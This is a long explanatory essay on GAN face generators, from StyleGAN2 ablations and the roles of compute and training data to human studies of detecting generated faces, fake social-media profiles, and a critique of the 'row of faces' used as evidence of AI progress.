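StyleGAN's design seems to suit faces better than more varied pictures. *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2020) compared StyleGAN2 on FFHQ with BigGAN, a 2018 design known for its pictures of many kinds of object. About half of BigGAN's training runs failed, while all of StyleGAN2's reached nearly the same FID. But *StudioGAN* found that StyleGAN2 was harder to train than BigGAN on datasets whose categories differ greatly from each other. Some of the quality gain credited to StyleGAN's architecture therefore comes from how well it matches the data.

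### Stripping StyleGAN2 and rebuilding it

In their 2025 rebuild of StyleGAN2, Huang and colleagues removed ten features in a single step, then scored a new loss and each stage of new networks separately.

Their loss compares images in pairs. In the usual loss, the generator can succeed by pushing all its fakes just over one boundary, which encourages mode collapse. The relativistic loss, which Jolicoeur-Martineau proposed in 2018, depends only on how much higher a photograph $x$ scores than a fake $G(z)$:

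$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x,z}\left[\log\left(1 + e^{-(D(x) - D(G(z)))}\right)\right]$$

The discriminator is trained to lower $L$ and the generator to raise it. If a photograph scores 3 and a fake scores 1, the pair contributes 0.13. If the fake also scores 3, the pair contributes 0.69. Because each fake is compared with particular photographs, the discriminator keeps a boundary near every photograph, and producing only a few kinds of image does less to raise $L$.

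This loss does not converge reliably by itself. Huang and colleagues added two penalties on the discriminator's slope, R1 at photographs and R2 at generated images. They tested combinations of loss and penalty on an artificial dataset with 1,000 equally common kinds of image. With R1 alone, training collapsed early under both the standard and the relativistic loss. With both penalties, the generator reproduced 693 of the 1,000 kinds under the standard loss and all of them under the relativistic loss.

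They then trained each version of the networks on FFHQ at 256×256 pixels until the discriminator had processed 5 million photographs:

| Configuration | FID |
| --- | --- |
| StyleGAN2 | 7.52 |
| Ten features removed | 12.46 |
| Relativistic loss with R1 and R2 | 11.65 |
| Modern residual networks | 9.95 |
| Grouped convolutions, wider layers | 7.51 |
| Widest part of each block moved to the middle | 7.05 |

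In a grouped convolution, each filter takes input from only a few of the feature maps, here 16, instead of all of them. This requires fewer weights, which allowed the team to use wider layers. The finished generator has 23.1 million weights, slightly fewer than StyleGAN2's 24.8 million at this resolution.

FID fell by 5.41 from the stripped version to the final one. The new loss accounts for 0.81 of this, or 15 percent, and the new networks for the rest. That probably understates the loss's contribution, because Huang and colleagues say it made training stable enough for them to improve the networks. Their comparison doesn't include a version with the new networks and the old loss, which would have tested this.

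The removal step is also hard to interpret. It worsened the score by 4.94 points, but the ten features were not the only change. The generator also lost almost a quarter of its weights, the latent code shrank from 512 numbers to 64, and the team had to cut the learning rate fiftyfold. The results also have no error bars, because each run took days or weeks. The final lead of 0.47 over StyleGAN2 is therefore less certain than the much larger gain from the new networks.

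Huang and colleagues describe the stripped network as still resembling DCGAN, from 2015, and report what happened when they undid the main differences. Training often failed without the R1 penalty, with a higher learning rate or momentum, or with batch normalisation. DCGAN had relied on both momentum and batch normalisation. Cruder resizing or different activations left training stable but made the images worse. Much of what researchers learned about stability after 2015 thus comes down to a few settings, two of which reversed DCGAN's advice.

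### Computing power

Longer training and tuning together lowered FID almost as much as the modern networks did. Huang and colleagues took their final design, increased training from 5 million to 200 million images, and tuned the settings. FID fell from 7.05 to 2.75, a drop of 4.30, compared with 4.60 from the modern networks. How much of the drop came from longer training and how much from tuning is unknown.

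Larger images need more computation. The 2014 faces had 48×48 grey pixels, and StyleGAN's have 1024×1024 in colour. That is 455 times as many pixels and, with three colour values per pixel, 1,365 times as many numbers. Generating images this large would not have been feasible without faster processors and more memory.

From 2017 on, though, the cost of training the final model grew slowly:

| Face generator | Training on V100 GPUs | FID on FFHQ |
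| --- | --- | --- |
| Progressive GAN, 2017 | 32 GPU-days | 8.04 |
| StyleGAN, 2018 | about 56 GPU-days | 4.40 |
| StyleGAN2, 2019 | about 72 GPU-days | 2.84 |

The 32 GPU-days are for the original CelebA-HQ model, while the score of 8.04 comes from the later retraining on FFHQ. Computation somewhat more than doubled in two years, a small increase compared with the growth in resolution before 2017. Better software also allowed more training per GPU-day. StyleGAN trained at 37 images per second on eight GPUs, and StyleGAN2, before it was enlarged, trained at 61. In 2020, Karras and colleagues matched StyleGAN2's quality on 256×256 faces with a lighter version that ran 4.6 times faster.

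The cost of the final model leaves out nearly all the computation behind it. The StyleGAN2 paper breaks down the whole project:

| Purpose | GPU-years |
| --- | --- |
| Initial exploration | 20.25 |
| Exploration for the paper | 13.71 |
| Other runs reported in the paper | 7.20 |
| Runs left out of the paper | 4.73 |
| Public release | 4.62 |
| Video and figures | 0.31 |
| Final face model | 0.23 |
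| Total | 51.05 |

Training the final face model took less than half a percent of the total computation, and exploration took two thirds. The researchers chose what to try next themselves, without automated tools to search for settings or network designs. The effects of computing power and tuning effort are hard to separate because most of the computing power went into tuning. Nvidia's 2020 study of small datasets used even more computation, about 135 GPU-years.

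That study includes a rare measurement of the effect of tuning alone, on the small object photographs of CIFAR-10. The study's new training method lowered FID from 8.32 to 5.33, and tuning the network and settings to the dataset lowered it further to 2.92. Tuning therefore lowered FID by 2.41 points, nearly as much as the 2.99 from the new method.

A simplified GAN can still take a lot of compute to train. Huang and colleagues trained their final face model for about three weeks on eight A6000 GPUs, or about 168 GPU-days. StyleGAN2 took less than half as many GPU-days and produced images with 16 times as many pixels, although the two models used different kinds of GPU that are not directly comparable.

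### The number of photographs

The datasets shrank from about 350,000 images for DCGAN to 70,000 in FFHQ, so the progress probably did not come from having more photographs. The later photographs were sharper, larger and more carefully aligned, and their quality may well have mattered more than their quantity. A good test would be to train one generator on the same CelebA photographs before and after Nvidia's processing and show people the results, but none of these studies did this.

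The evidence on quantity is better. In 2020, Karras and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on random subsets of FFHQ at 256×256 pixels. Training always started well, but with fewer photographs FID stopped improving sooner and then got worse. The discriminator was memorising its training photographs. It scored other real photographs increasingly like fakes, so its feedback to the generator became useless. With fewer than 30,000 photographs, the faces were generally poor and lacked variety. CelebA-HQ has exactly 30,000, but Nvidia also trained on mirror images, which in the 2020 experiments helped almost as much as doubling the dataset.

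Their remedy was to distort every image, real or generated, before passing it to the discriminator. This could teach the generator to produce distorted faces, but Karras and colleagues showed that in theory it does not, as long as the distortions leave enough information to work out what the original collection looked like. Suppose a program rotates 80 percent of images by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, chosen at random. Then 40 percent of the photographs end up upright and 20 percent in each other position. A generator that made sideways faces would produce different proportions, which the discriminator could detect. If the program rotated every image, each position would get 25 percent, and the discriminator could not detect sideways faces.

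The right amount of distortion depends on how badly the discriminator is overfitting, so the program adjusts it during training. It aims for the discriminator to give about 80 percent of the training photographs a positive score, and distorts more often when the share is higher. *A Comprehensive Survey on Data-Efficient GANs in Image Generation* (2022) collects the resulting FID scores, all measured against the full 70,000 photographs:

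| Training photographs | StyleGAN2 | StyleGAN2 with adaptive distortion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 49.68 | 10.96 |
| 1,000 | 100.16 | 21.29 |

For comparison, Huang and colleagues list an FID of 3.78 for StyleGAN2 on the full dataset at the same resolution. Cutting the dataset from 70,000 photographs to 5,000 therefore raised FID by about 46 points, far more than any design change in Nvidia's experiments. Adaptive distortion reversed most of that increase.

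The score for 1,000 photographs is unreliable because FID breaks down with so few. A program that replayed those photographs would have scored about the same as the generator with adaptive distortion. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) repeats the finding that overfitting no longer occurred even on small datasets. But with 2,000 photographs, the adaptive method ended up distorting nearly every image, which is beyond the safe limit, and FID began to worsen. With the full FFHQ dataset and its mirror images, every kind of distortion did harm. A shortage of photographs was probably no longer the main problem at that size.

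Training can also start from a generator already trained on other images. Training on FFHQ went equally well whether the starting generator had been trained on CelebA-HQ faces or on dogs. The variety of the earlier images seemed to matter more than whether they showed faces.

### The same faces without a GAN

Comparing GANs with other methods trained on the same photographs helps to separate the contribution of the data from that of the GAN. In the equal-tuning study, every GAN loss beat the variational autoencoder on CelebA faces. The best GAN scored 30.0 and the autoencoder 85.7, where lower is better. Aligned photographs alone were therefore not enough to produce good faces at that image size.

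A year later, a different method did much better on CelebA-HQ. Kingma and Dhariwal (2018), in *Glow*, trained a *flow*, a network whose every step can run backwards. Run in one direction, it turns a photograph $x$ into a latent code $z$ with a simple bell-curve distribution. Run in the other, it turns a random code into a face. Since nothing is lost on the way, the probability of a photograph has an exact formula:

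$$\log p(x) = \log p(z) + \log\left|\det\frac{dz}{dx}\right|$$

The last term corrects for stretching. If the network doubled a single number, so that $z = 2x$, values spread over one unit of $x$ would cover two units of $z$, and the correction would be $\log 2$. Training raises the probability of the photographs directly, without a discriminator. But the code must contain as many numbers as the image, which is 196,608 for a 256×256 colour face, compared with 512 for StyleGAN.

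Kingma and Dhariwal called Glow's results realistic-looking, and a single GPU could generate a face in about 130 milliseconds. They sampled latent codes closer to the centre of the distribution than in training, much like truncation. They scored Glow by how well it compresses images, so its score is not comparable with the GANs' FID. Its faces also had a sixteenth as many pixels as Nvidia's. Glow still shows that plausible faces at a moderate size did not require adversarial training in 2018.

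Huang and colleagues list FID scores for later models on FFHQ at 256×256 pixels, including diffusion models:

| Model | Type | Network passes per face | FID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huang and colleagues, 2025 | GAN | 1 | 2.75 |
| StyleGAN2 | GAN | 1 | 3.78 |
| StyleGAN3, shifts and rotations | GAN | 1 | 3.92 |
| Latent diffusion | Diffusion | 200 | 4.98 |
| Diffusion autoencoder | Diffusion | 500 | 5.81 |
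| ADM | Diffusion | 500 | 8.41 |

The GANs have better scores in this table and are much faster. But diffusion models tend to do worse on FID than in human ratings, so their faces may have looked as good or better. At 64×64 pixels, the diffusion model EDM scored 2.39, better than StyleGAN2's 3.32, while an older diffusion model scored 25.95 on the same photographs. The choice of diffusion model therefore made more difference there than the choice between a GAN and a diffusion model.

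## Whether people could tell the faces from photographs

In 2019, people who looked carefully could usually tell full-size StyleGAN faces from photographs. StyleGAN2, which Nvidia introduced that December, made many faces that people could not tell from photographs, although its random output was still somewhat easier to spot. Results vary widely even for a single generator, depending on which faces the researchers chose and how they showed them.

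### The HYPE benchmark

Before 2019, researchers who had people judge generated images mostly improvised their own methods. *HYPE* (Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, 2019) proposed a standard test with two versions.

In the untimed version, 30 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk each see 50 generated images and 50 training photographs, one at a time, for as long as they like. The score is the share of all images they misjudge. Guessing would give a score of 50 percent, and a higher score means the fakes look more real than the photographs.

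In the timed version, each image appears for between a tenth of a second and one second, followed by noise patterns that erase any afterimage. The program shortens the exposure when the person does well and lengthens it after mistakes, to find the exposure at which they are right about 75 percent of the time. More realistic images need longer exposures to reach that accuracy.

The judges were better than average, since to qualify they had to correctly identify at least 65 percent of photographs and 65 percent of fakes in a trial run. They also earned two cents for each correct answer, and in the untimed version they knew that half the images were fake.

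| Generator | Photographs and image size | Misjudged, no time limit | Exposure needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StyleGAN, with truncation | FFHQ, 1024×1024 | 27.6% | 363 ms |
| StyleGAN, without truncation | FFHQ, 1024×1024 | 19.0% | 241 ms |
| StyleGAN, with truncation | CelebA, 64×64 | 50.7% | 439 ms |
| Progressive GAN of 2017 | CelebA, 64×64 | 40.3% | 364 ms |
| BEGAN | CelebA, 64×64 | 10.0% | about 100 ms |
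| Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty | CelebA, 64×64 | 3.8% | about 100 ms |

At full size, people correctly judged 72 percent of images when StyleGAN's faces were truncated and 81 percent when they were not. Truncation made the faces more convincing but worsened FID from 4.4 to 13.8, because it also made them less varied. Across the six face models in the table, FID barely correlated with human judgement, though six models are too few to prove much.

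At 64×64 pixels, StyleGAN's faces were as good as photographs, and the 2017 generator's came fairly close. But real photographs also lose most of their detail at that size, so they are much easier to match.

Zhou and colleagues did not test the 2017 generator at full size, but *Testing Human Ability To Detect "Deepfake" Images of Human Faces* (Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg, 2022) describes an experiment that included its CelebA-HQ faces. Participants were right 79 percent of the time with those faces, 75 percent with StyleGAN faces learned from the same photographs, and 64 percent with StyleGAN faces learned from FFHQ. The order is plausible, but the experiment had only 20 participants, and each had first gone through 20,000 labelled examples.

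### How 50 percent accuracy can hide a bias

The score of 50.7 percent for small StyleGAN faces looks like the result of coin-flipping. However, people misjudged 62.2 percent of the fakes and only 39.3 percent of the photographs. For one person who saw 50 of each, that comes to roughly this:

| | Answered "real" | Answered "fake" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 generated faces | 31 | 19 |
| 50 photographs | 30 | 20 |

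The person in the table is right 49 times out of 100 (19 fakes plus 30 photographs), about as often as someone flipping a coin. They accept 31 of the fakes, compared with 25 for the coin flipper, because they lean towards "real" whatever they are looking at.

The measures used for rendered portraits separate the two effects. With 37.8 percent of fakes caught ($H$) and 39.3 percent of photographs wrongly called fake ($F$), sensitivity is

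$$d' = z(0.378) - z(0.393) \approx -0.31 + 0.27 = -0.04$$

and the bias, here measured by the criterion $C$, is

$$C = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(0.31 + 0.27) = 0.29$$

A positive $C$ means that people lean towards answering "real". A warning that makes them more suspicious can lower $C$ without changing $d'$. They then catch more fakes but also mistake more photographs for fakes, and their accuracy stays near 50 percent.

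### Nightingale and Farid's StyleGAN2 experiments

The claim that GAN faces had become indistinguishable from photographs rests largely on three experiments in *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy* (Nightingale and Farid, 2022). The experiments used 400 StyleGAN2 faces and 400 photographs from FFHQ.

According to *Synthetic faces* (Nightingale, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021), the team first picked generated faces that varied in gender, age and race. A neural network then found the most similar photographs for each face, and the researchers selected a match by hand, avoiding photographs with giveaways such as a complex background or other people. Bray and colleagues add that the team excluded generated faces with obvious flaws.

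In the first experiment, 315 Mechanical Turk workers saw a few examples of real and fake faces and then judged 128 faces, one at a time, with no time limit. They did not know that half were fake. Unlike the participants in the HYPE example, they performed close to chance. They were right 48.2 percent of the time, with a $d'$ of −0.09 and no bias towards either answer.

In the second experiment, 219 new participants received a lesson on common flaws and feedback on each answer. Their accuracy was 59.0 percent. Bray and colleagues object that the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two experiments, and that the results don't show whether the lesson or the feedback helped. They add that the lesson taught people to look for flaws, but the researchers had already removed the most obvious ones from the test. Training might therefore have helped more with ordinary StyleGAN2 faces.

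In the third experiment, 223 people rated how trustworthy the faces looked, from 1 to 7. The generated faces averaged 4.82 and the photographs 4.48. Smiles do not explain the difference, since 58.8 percent of the generated faces were smiling, compared with 65.5 percent of the photographed ones, according to Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces say researchers*. Nightingale and Farid suggest that generated faces look more like an average face, which people tend to trust. Bray and colleagues call the difference tiny and doubt that it matters in practice. Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers* reports the same effect for faces from diffusion models, so it is not specific to GANs.

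*A Study of the Human Perception of Synthetic Faces* (Shen, RichardWebster and colleagues, 2021) also found accuracy near 50 percent, but it is weaker evidence. Shen and colleagues showed 176 people a photograph next to a generated face and asked which was real or which was synthetic. Half of the generated faces came from StyleGAN2 and half from SREFI, a program that stitches together triangles cut from photographs of several people. People chose correctly for 49.1 percent of the pairs. New groups scored 49.7 percent when only the face was visible, and the same under altered lighting. The paper gives only combined results for the two programs, so it does not show whether StyleGAN2 was any more convincing than the stitched photographs.

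Their last experiment casts doubt on how hard the participants were trying. Shen and colleagues asked 66 workers whether two pictures showed the same person. The workers answered "same" for 50.3 percent of the pairs that showed the same person and 52.2 percent of the real pairs that showed different people. The researchers attributed this to the difficulty of recognising unfamiliar faces. But ordinary volunteers in a later study averaged 34 out of 40 on a standard face-matching test, so inattention seems at least as likely.

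### Random StyleGAN2 faces, with and without advice

Bray and colleagues tested StyleGAN2 using 50 faces from the generator, chosen at random rather than for quality, and 50 random FFHQ photographs. They showed each of 280 people 20 of the 100 images at 720×720 pixels, and gave a bonus to everyone who scored in the top half.

They assigned people at random to four groups. One group saw 20 labelled fakes beforehand. Two groups read descriptions of ten telltale signs, such as mismatched earrings, strange fabric and distorted faces in the background, and one of these also saw reminders under every image. The control group did an unrelated task.

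| Group | Photographs identified | Fakes identified | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 68% | 52% | 60% |
| Labelled examples | 60% | 62% | 61% |
| Advice once | 66% | 62% | 64% |
| Advice with reminders | 60% | 69% | 64% |

All four groups did better than chance, but their overall accuracy did not differ by a statistically significant amount. Advice with reminders raised detection of fakes by 17 points and lowered recognition of photographs by 8. Much of its effect was to make people say "fake" more often, as training had done with rendered portraits.

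People who noticed strange fabric or mismatched earrings were usually right that the face was fake. The sign people mentioned most was accessories that don't make sense, but those who relied on it were wrong almost as often as they were right.

Accuracy for individual images ranged from 30 to 85 percent and was below 50 percent for one image in five. Random StyleGAN2 output therefore included some faces that most people recognized as fake and others that most people took for photographs. Participants were about equally confident either way.

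### Super-recognisers and short training

*Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed recent experiment on GAN faces, which used StyleGAN3. The researchers compared ordinary participants with super-recognisers, who score far above average on tests of remembering and matching faces. The researchers selected 80 generated faces and 80 FFHQ photographs, none with hats, glasses, hands over the face or a second person. Participants had up to ten seconds for each image.

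Separate groups first had about five minutes of training. They saw six generated faces with their flaws pointed out, such as a single tooth in the middle of the mouth or an odd hairline, and practised on ten faces with feedback.

| Group | Fakes identified | d′ | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, untrained | 31% | −0.49 | 0.34 |
| Super-recognisers, untrained | 41% | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Ordinary, trained | 51% | −0.07 | 0.00 |
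| Super-recognisers, trained | 64% | 0.74 | −0.02 |

Both untrained groups tended to answer "real", but that bias cannot make $d'$ negative. The ordinary participants' $d'$ was negative because they accepted fakes as real more readily than photographs. A person with their average $d'$ and $C$ would call 72 percent of the fakes real and 54 percent of the photographs.

In 2023, psychologists reported that people judged white faces generated by StyleGAN2 to be human more often than photographs of white people, an effect they call AI hyperrealism. Gray and colleagues cite the explanation that generated faces look more average and familiar, and less memorable, than real ones. In their own experiment, people of all backgrounds tended to spot non-white fakes more easily than white ones. The generator may make better white faces because most of the people in FFHQ look white.

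Training removed the bias in both groups and improved sensitivity, which makes it more useful than the advice in Bray and colleagues' experiment appeared to be, but it only brought ordinary people up to chance. Trained people also looked for longer, which may explain some of the gain. The typical ordinary participant took 3.0 seconds per face with training and 1.6 without.

Super-recognisers gained about as much from training as other people did. Gray and colleagues take this as a sign that super-recognisers' advantage comes from something other than spotting flaws, because people who already noticed the flaws should have had less to learn.

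In a second experiment, participants saw a fake and a photograph side by side, so a tendency to answer "real" could not affect the results. Ordinary participants picked out the fake in 42 percent of pairs without training and 48 percent with it. For super-recognisers, the figures were 54 and 64 percent.

Super-recognisers did better with StyleGAN2 faces. PsyPost's *Why most people fail to spot AI generated faces* describes an experiment with 36 super-recognisers and 89 other people. According to Gray and colleagues, those super-recognisers performed above chance without training. Gray and colleagues think their own participants did worse because StyleGAN3's faces are more realistic. That is possible, but StyleGAN3's FID on aligned faces is no better than StyleGAN2's, and its main improvement was in how details move. The choice of images could explain the difference just as well.

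A 2026 experiment at the Australian National University trained people to notice their overall impression of a face, including its symmetry, instead of looking for flaws. All 45 participants improved, and their average accuracy nearly doubled. The Martlet, a student newspaper at the University of Victoria in Canada, reports that an online repeat there improved identification by 30 percent in under an hour. This is a much larger gain than training on flaws produced, and the method doesn't depend on generators continuing to make the same mistakes.

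Researchers have also begun testing faces from newer systems. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) used ChatGPT to generate faces and found that people could not tell the images from photographs, even when they knew the face. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (2026) concluded that people do not have one general ability to detect both synthetic faces and synthetic voices.

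### Why the results differ

| Test | Generator | Choice of fakes | Correct without training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhou and colleagues | StyleGAN, truncated | Random | 72% |
| Bray and colleagues | StyleGAN2 | Random | 60% |
| Nightingale and Farid | StyleGAN2 | Obvious flaws excluded | 48% |
| Shen and colleagues, pairs | StyleGAN2 and SREFI | Random, from a website and a stitching program | 49% |
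| Gray and colleagues, pairs | StyleGAN3 | No hats, glasses or second people | 42% |

The selection of images probably matters most. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (2026) used 80 of Nightingale and Farid's 800 images. To get faces that people usually judge correctly, it chose them from 156 that people had judged with between 64 and 84 percent accuracy. In Nightingale and Farid's data, average accuracy was 71 percent for those 80 images and 48 percent for all 800.

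Random faces are the right test of a generator's typical output, but selected faces may be a better test of the risk of deception, since someone who needs a fake portrait can keep generating faces until one looks real.

**Image size** also seems to matter, because small images hide details in the hair, teeth and earrings that can reveal a generated face. People misjudged 27.6 percent of images when testing StyleGAN at 1024×1024 and 50.7 percent at 64×64, but the training photographs also differed. In earlier tests with rendered portraits, changing the size between 100 and 600 pixels made little difference.

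Generated faces are harder to spot when people see them very briefly. In the HYPE tests, people needed about a third of a second to spot truncated StyleGAN faces reliably. The evidence is mixed on whether looking for longer than a second or two helps. In the study by Gray and colleagues, trained participants of ordinary ability who took longer on single faces were better at telling real from generated ones, but the untrained groups showed no such pattern.

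Half the images in all these experiments were fake, a far higher share than in daily life. Bray and colleagues did not tell people the share, and the control group labelled only 8.4 of 20 images as fake when about 10 were. People who rarely expect fakes would presumably accept even more of them. When fakes are rare, most of the images people flag can also turn out to be real. Suppose one portrait in 1,000 is fake and someone as accurate as the control group checks 10,000 portraits. They would catch about 5 of the 10 fakes and wrongly flag about 3,160 photographs.

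Knowing about artefacts helps only if the images contain them and people look in the right place. The effect of this knowledge is also hard to separate from that of motivation. The HYPE judges had already passed a test and earned money for correct answers, which probably explains part of their higher accuracy.

The results of these tests don't necessarily apply to software. Wang and colleagues list a program that correctly classified 99.8 percent of a set of StyleGAN2 faces and FFHQ photographs.

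### Demonstration sites and fake profiles

From 2019, people without technical skill could get a GAN face from the website This Person Does Not Exist, which shows a new one each time the page reloads. By the time of Bray and colleagues' experiment, the site used StyleGAN2 and produced a face every two seconds.

People soon used such faces to deceive. In 2019, a LinkedIn profile under the name "Katie Jones" used a portrait that experts believed was AI-generated. Shen and colleagues cite a news report from that year in which experts said a spy had used such a face to connect with targets. They note that a generated face also defeats reverse image search, which can expose a stolen photograph by finding the original.

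Before the 2020 US elections, a 17-year-old student invented a candidate for Congress and gave him a face from This Person Does Not Exist. Nightingale and Farid report that Twitter verified the candidate's account.

These cases show that the faces were good enough for profile pictures, but not how often people used them that way. *Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces* measured this on Twitter, using 254,275 accounts that were active on one day in June 2023. A program flagged 1,181 profile pictures with eyes in the positions typical of GAN faces, and two researchers checked each one. They agreed that 54 were very likely generated and that 113 were at least likely to be. That is between 0.021 and 0.044 percent of the accounts studied, or roughly 8,500 to 17,900 of all Twitter accounts active on a given day.

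The true share is probably higher, because the method misses faces that someone has tilted or stretched and faces from other kinds of generator. *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* used a different method, left accounts with default pictures out of the total, and found a share of 0.052 percent.

The researchers also studied 1,420 fake accounts with GAN faces that they and another Twitter user had found. The largest group, 1,066 accounts, reposted messages in a coordinated way, and another 246 promoted scams with faked screenshots of Elon Musk's posts. Of the 604 profile pictures they examined closely, 60 percent had obvious defects, such as earrings that merged into the ear. Many of the people behind these accounts evidently did not need a face that would survive careful inspection, or did not bother to find one.

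## The row of faces as an illustration of fast AI progress

By 2019, when formal tests of StyleGAN faces on human judges began, people were already using a simpler demonstration, a row of GAN faces arranged by year. Researchers and journalists reused it, and OpenAI's staff made the same comparison in testimony to the US Congress. The faces did improve, but some of the improvement seen in the row came from better photographs, changes in what the papers were trying to do, and the choice of samples, rather than from better methods. The row is even weaker evidence about AI in general, as the people who first published it partly acknowledged.

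### Origin and later versions

The row seems to have started with *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2018 report by Brundage, Avin and 24 colleagues on how people might use AI to do harm. A graph in a background chapter shows that accuracy at recognising objects in photographs rose from about 70 to 98 percent in some five years, passing the human score of 95. Four faces follow, one each from the first GAN paper, DCGAN, CoGAN and the 2017 progressive-growing paper. Brundage and colleagues found the faces "even more striking" than the graph. They wrote that AI systems could now produce images "nearly indistinguishable from photographs", and worried that people would use such images to impersonate others online or sway public opinion.

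The evidence suggests that the row came from the report by Brundage and colleagues, though an older copy may exist in somebody's slides. Goodfellow (2018) showed a row of faces dated 2014 to 2017 in *Introduction to GANs*, a conference tutorial given on 22 June 2018, under the title "3.5 Years of Progress on Faces", and credited it to Brundage and colleagues. As the inventor of GANs, he would hardly have needed to borrow the row from a policy report if a version had already been circulating among GAN researchers.

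Karras and colleagues had already put pictures from different papers side by side in 2017, when they copied generated bedrooms from earlier papers to compare with their own. Their figure compared methods, whereas a row arranged by date also suggests how fast the images improved.

When StyleGAN appeared in December 2018, journalists left out the intermediate faces in the row. PetaPixel's *These Portraits Were Made by AI* (2018) shows faces from the 2014 paper followed by the new ones, and credits The Verge with pointing out how young GANs were. It suggests that most people might not be able to tell the new portraits were fake, even close up. That was premature, since the judges in the HYPE tests were usually right about full-size faces.

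The best-known version followed on 15 January 2019, when Goodfellow posted five faces on Twitter with the words "4.5 years of GAN progress on face generation" and links to the five papers, the fifth of which was StyleGAN. Mathpix's introduction to the subject, *Generative Adversarial Networks*, opens with the post.

In December 2022, Max Roser extended the series to nine images in Our World in Data's *The brief history of artificial intelligence*. StyleGAN2 represents 2019. For the next three images, Roser used models that are not GANs: a diffusion model for 2020, OpenAI's DALL-E for 2021 and Google's Imagen for 2022. DALL-E and Imagen make pictures from written descriptions. The last image shows a crowned Pomeranian on a throne between two tiger soldiers, but Freethink's republication of the article nevertheless captions the whole series as human faces.

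The World Economic Forum (2022) republished the nine images the same month. Roser edited the article's grammar and layout in October 2024, and Our World in Data archived a copy in March 2026. The series has therefore stayed in circulation well after GANs stopped being the leading image generators.

### The faces in Congress

Two OpenAI employees made the same comparison to American legislators in 2018, but their written statements did not include the picture. In April, Clark, who co-wrote the February report, told a House subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2018) that techniques invented in 2014 had led to fake images, audio and video that "approach photorealism". He added that these advances used the same basic technology as image and speech recognition, much of it public, and ran on ordinary hardware, so progress was "set to accelerate".

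In June, OpenAI's co-founder said in *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman* that the best generated images of 2014 were low-resolution pictures of fake people, and that by 2017 they were photorealistic faces that humans had trouble telling from real ones. A footnote cites the page of the report with the four faces. Brockman listed this progress alongside advances in translation, speech recognition and games, then argued that artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, might arrive sooner than commonly expected.

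Neither the report nor the testimony cites a test with human viewers. In the small experiment that Bray and colleagues describe, heavily trained participants could usually spot full-size faces from the 2017 generator. Brockman's starting point is also wrong unless "generated" means generated by a neural network. Visual effects studios had made photorealistic faces years before 2014, and according to PetaPixel, 75 percent of the photos in IKEA's 2014 catalogue were computer-generated.

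### Why people kept reusing it

Anyone can look at the row of faces and see, without training, that the later ones are better. Readers of the image recognition graph need to know what the test was and which system set the starting score, which varies between versions. Brundage and colleagues start from about 70 percent, Brockman from 75 percent in 2011, and Clark from about 85 percent in 2012, after neural networks had taken over.

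The consistency between panels also helped. Each shows a face, the dates go up by one year at a time, and until Roser's extension every image came from a GAN, so a viewer has little reason to suspect that anything except the technology has changed. The format is also easy to update by adding the newest face at the end.

Mathpix's more general explanation is that often only the most visual advances in AI reach the mainstream media. If so, the AI research the public sees is skewed towards pictures. Roser's version was also easier to reuse, because Our World in Data lets anyone republish its work if they give credit.

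### The argument behind the picture

The row has almost no text, so viewers have to supply the argument themselves. To conclude from it that AI is improving quickly and will go on doing so, they need four premises:

1. The panels are comparable, so that each fairly represents what GANs could do that year.
2. The faces improved because the methods improved.
3. Other abilities of AI are improving about as fast as face generation.
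4. The improvement will continue.

Goodfellow's caption mentions only GANs and faces, so it depends only on the premises that the panels are comparable and that the methods are responsible for the improvement. Brundage and colleagues went somewhat further, calling recent results, including the faces, "early indicators of the potential of AI" on the grounds that the techniques were often general-purpose and had received serious attention for less than a decade. Clark and Brockman relied on all four premises.

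### Comparing the panels

| Panel | Paper appeared | Pixels | Colour | Training photographs | Main aim of the paper | How the sample was picked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First GAN | June 2014 | 48×48 | Grey | Toronto Face Database, 112,234 | Introduce a training method | Random draws |
| DCGAN | November 2015 | 64×64 | Colour | Web searches, about 350,000 | Learn features without labels | Disputed |
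| CoGAN | June 2016 | 128×128 | Colour | CelebA, 202,599 | Generate matching pairs of images | Unclear |
| Progressive growing | October 2017 | 1024×1024 | Colour | CelebA-HQ, 30,000 | Better, more varied and larger images | Best-known faces are "selected" |
| StyleGAN | December 2018 | 1024×1024 | Colour | FFHQ, 70,000 | Control over the image, and quality | Truncated; any further selection unclear |

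Colour exaggerates the change. The 2014 face is grey because the photographs in the Toronto Face Database were grey. GANs could already generate colour images, and Goodfellow and colleagues included some of objects in the same paper. The grey probably makes the first panel look much older. Roser calls that panel "a primitive image of a pixelated face in black and white".

The training photographs also differ in quality, which again makes the methods look better than they were. The 2016 generator was trained on the original CelebA photographs, and the 2017 generator on a selection of them that Nvidia had cleaned and enlarged. Some of the difference between those two panels therefore comes from the training data.

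Viewers of the row may not realize that only the last two teams were mainly trying to improve the quality of generated images. A team with Nvidia's budget that focused only on portraits could probably have produced a better face in 2015 or 2016 than the row shows. The jump in quality in 2017 is therefore partly due to greater effort.

Sample selection works in the same direction. The row begins with a random draw and ends with faces that Nvidia's researchers had selected or generated with truncation. Truncation alone made StyleGAN's faces noticeably harder to identify as fake in the HYPE tests. The row also shows only one face per year, and someone chose each one. Random StyleGAN2 faces varied so much in Bray and colleagues' experiment that a single face is poor evidence of a generator's typical output.

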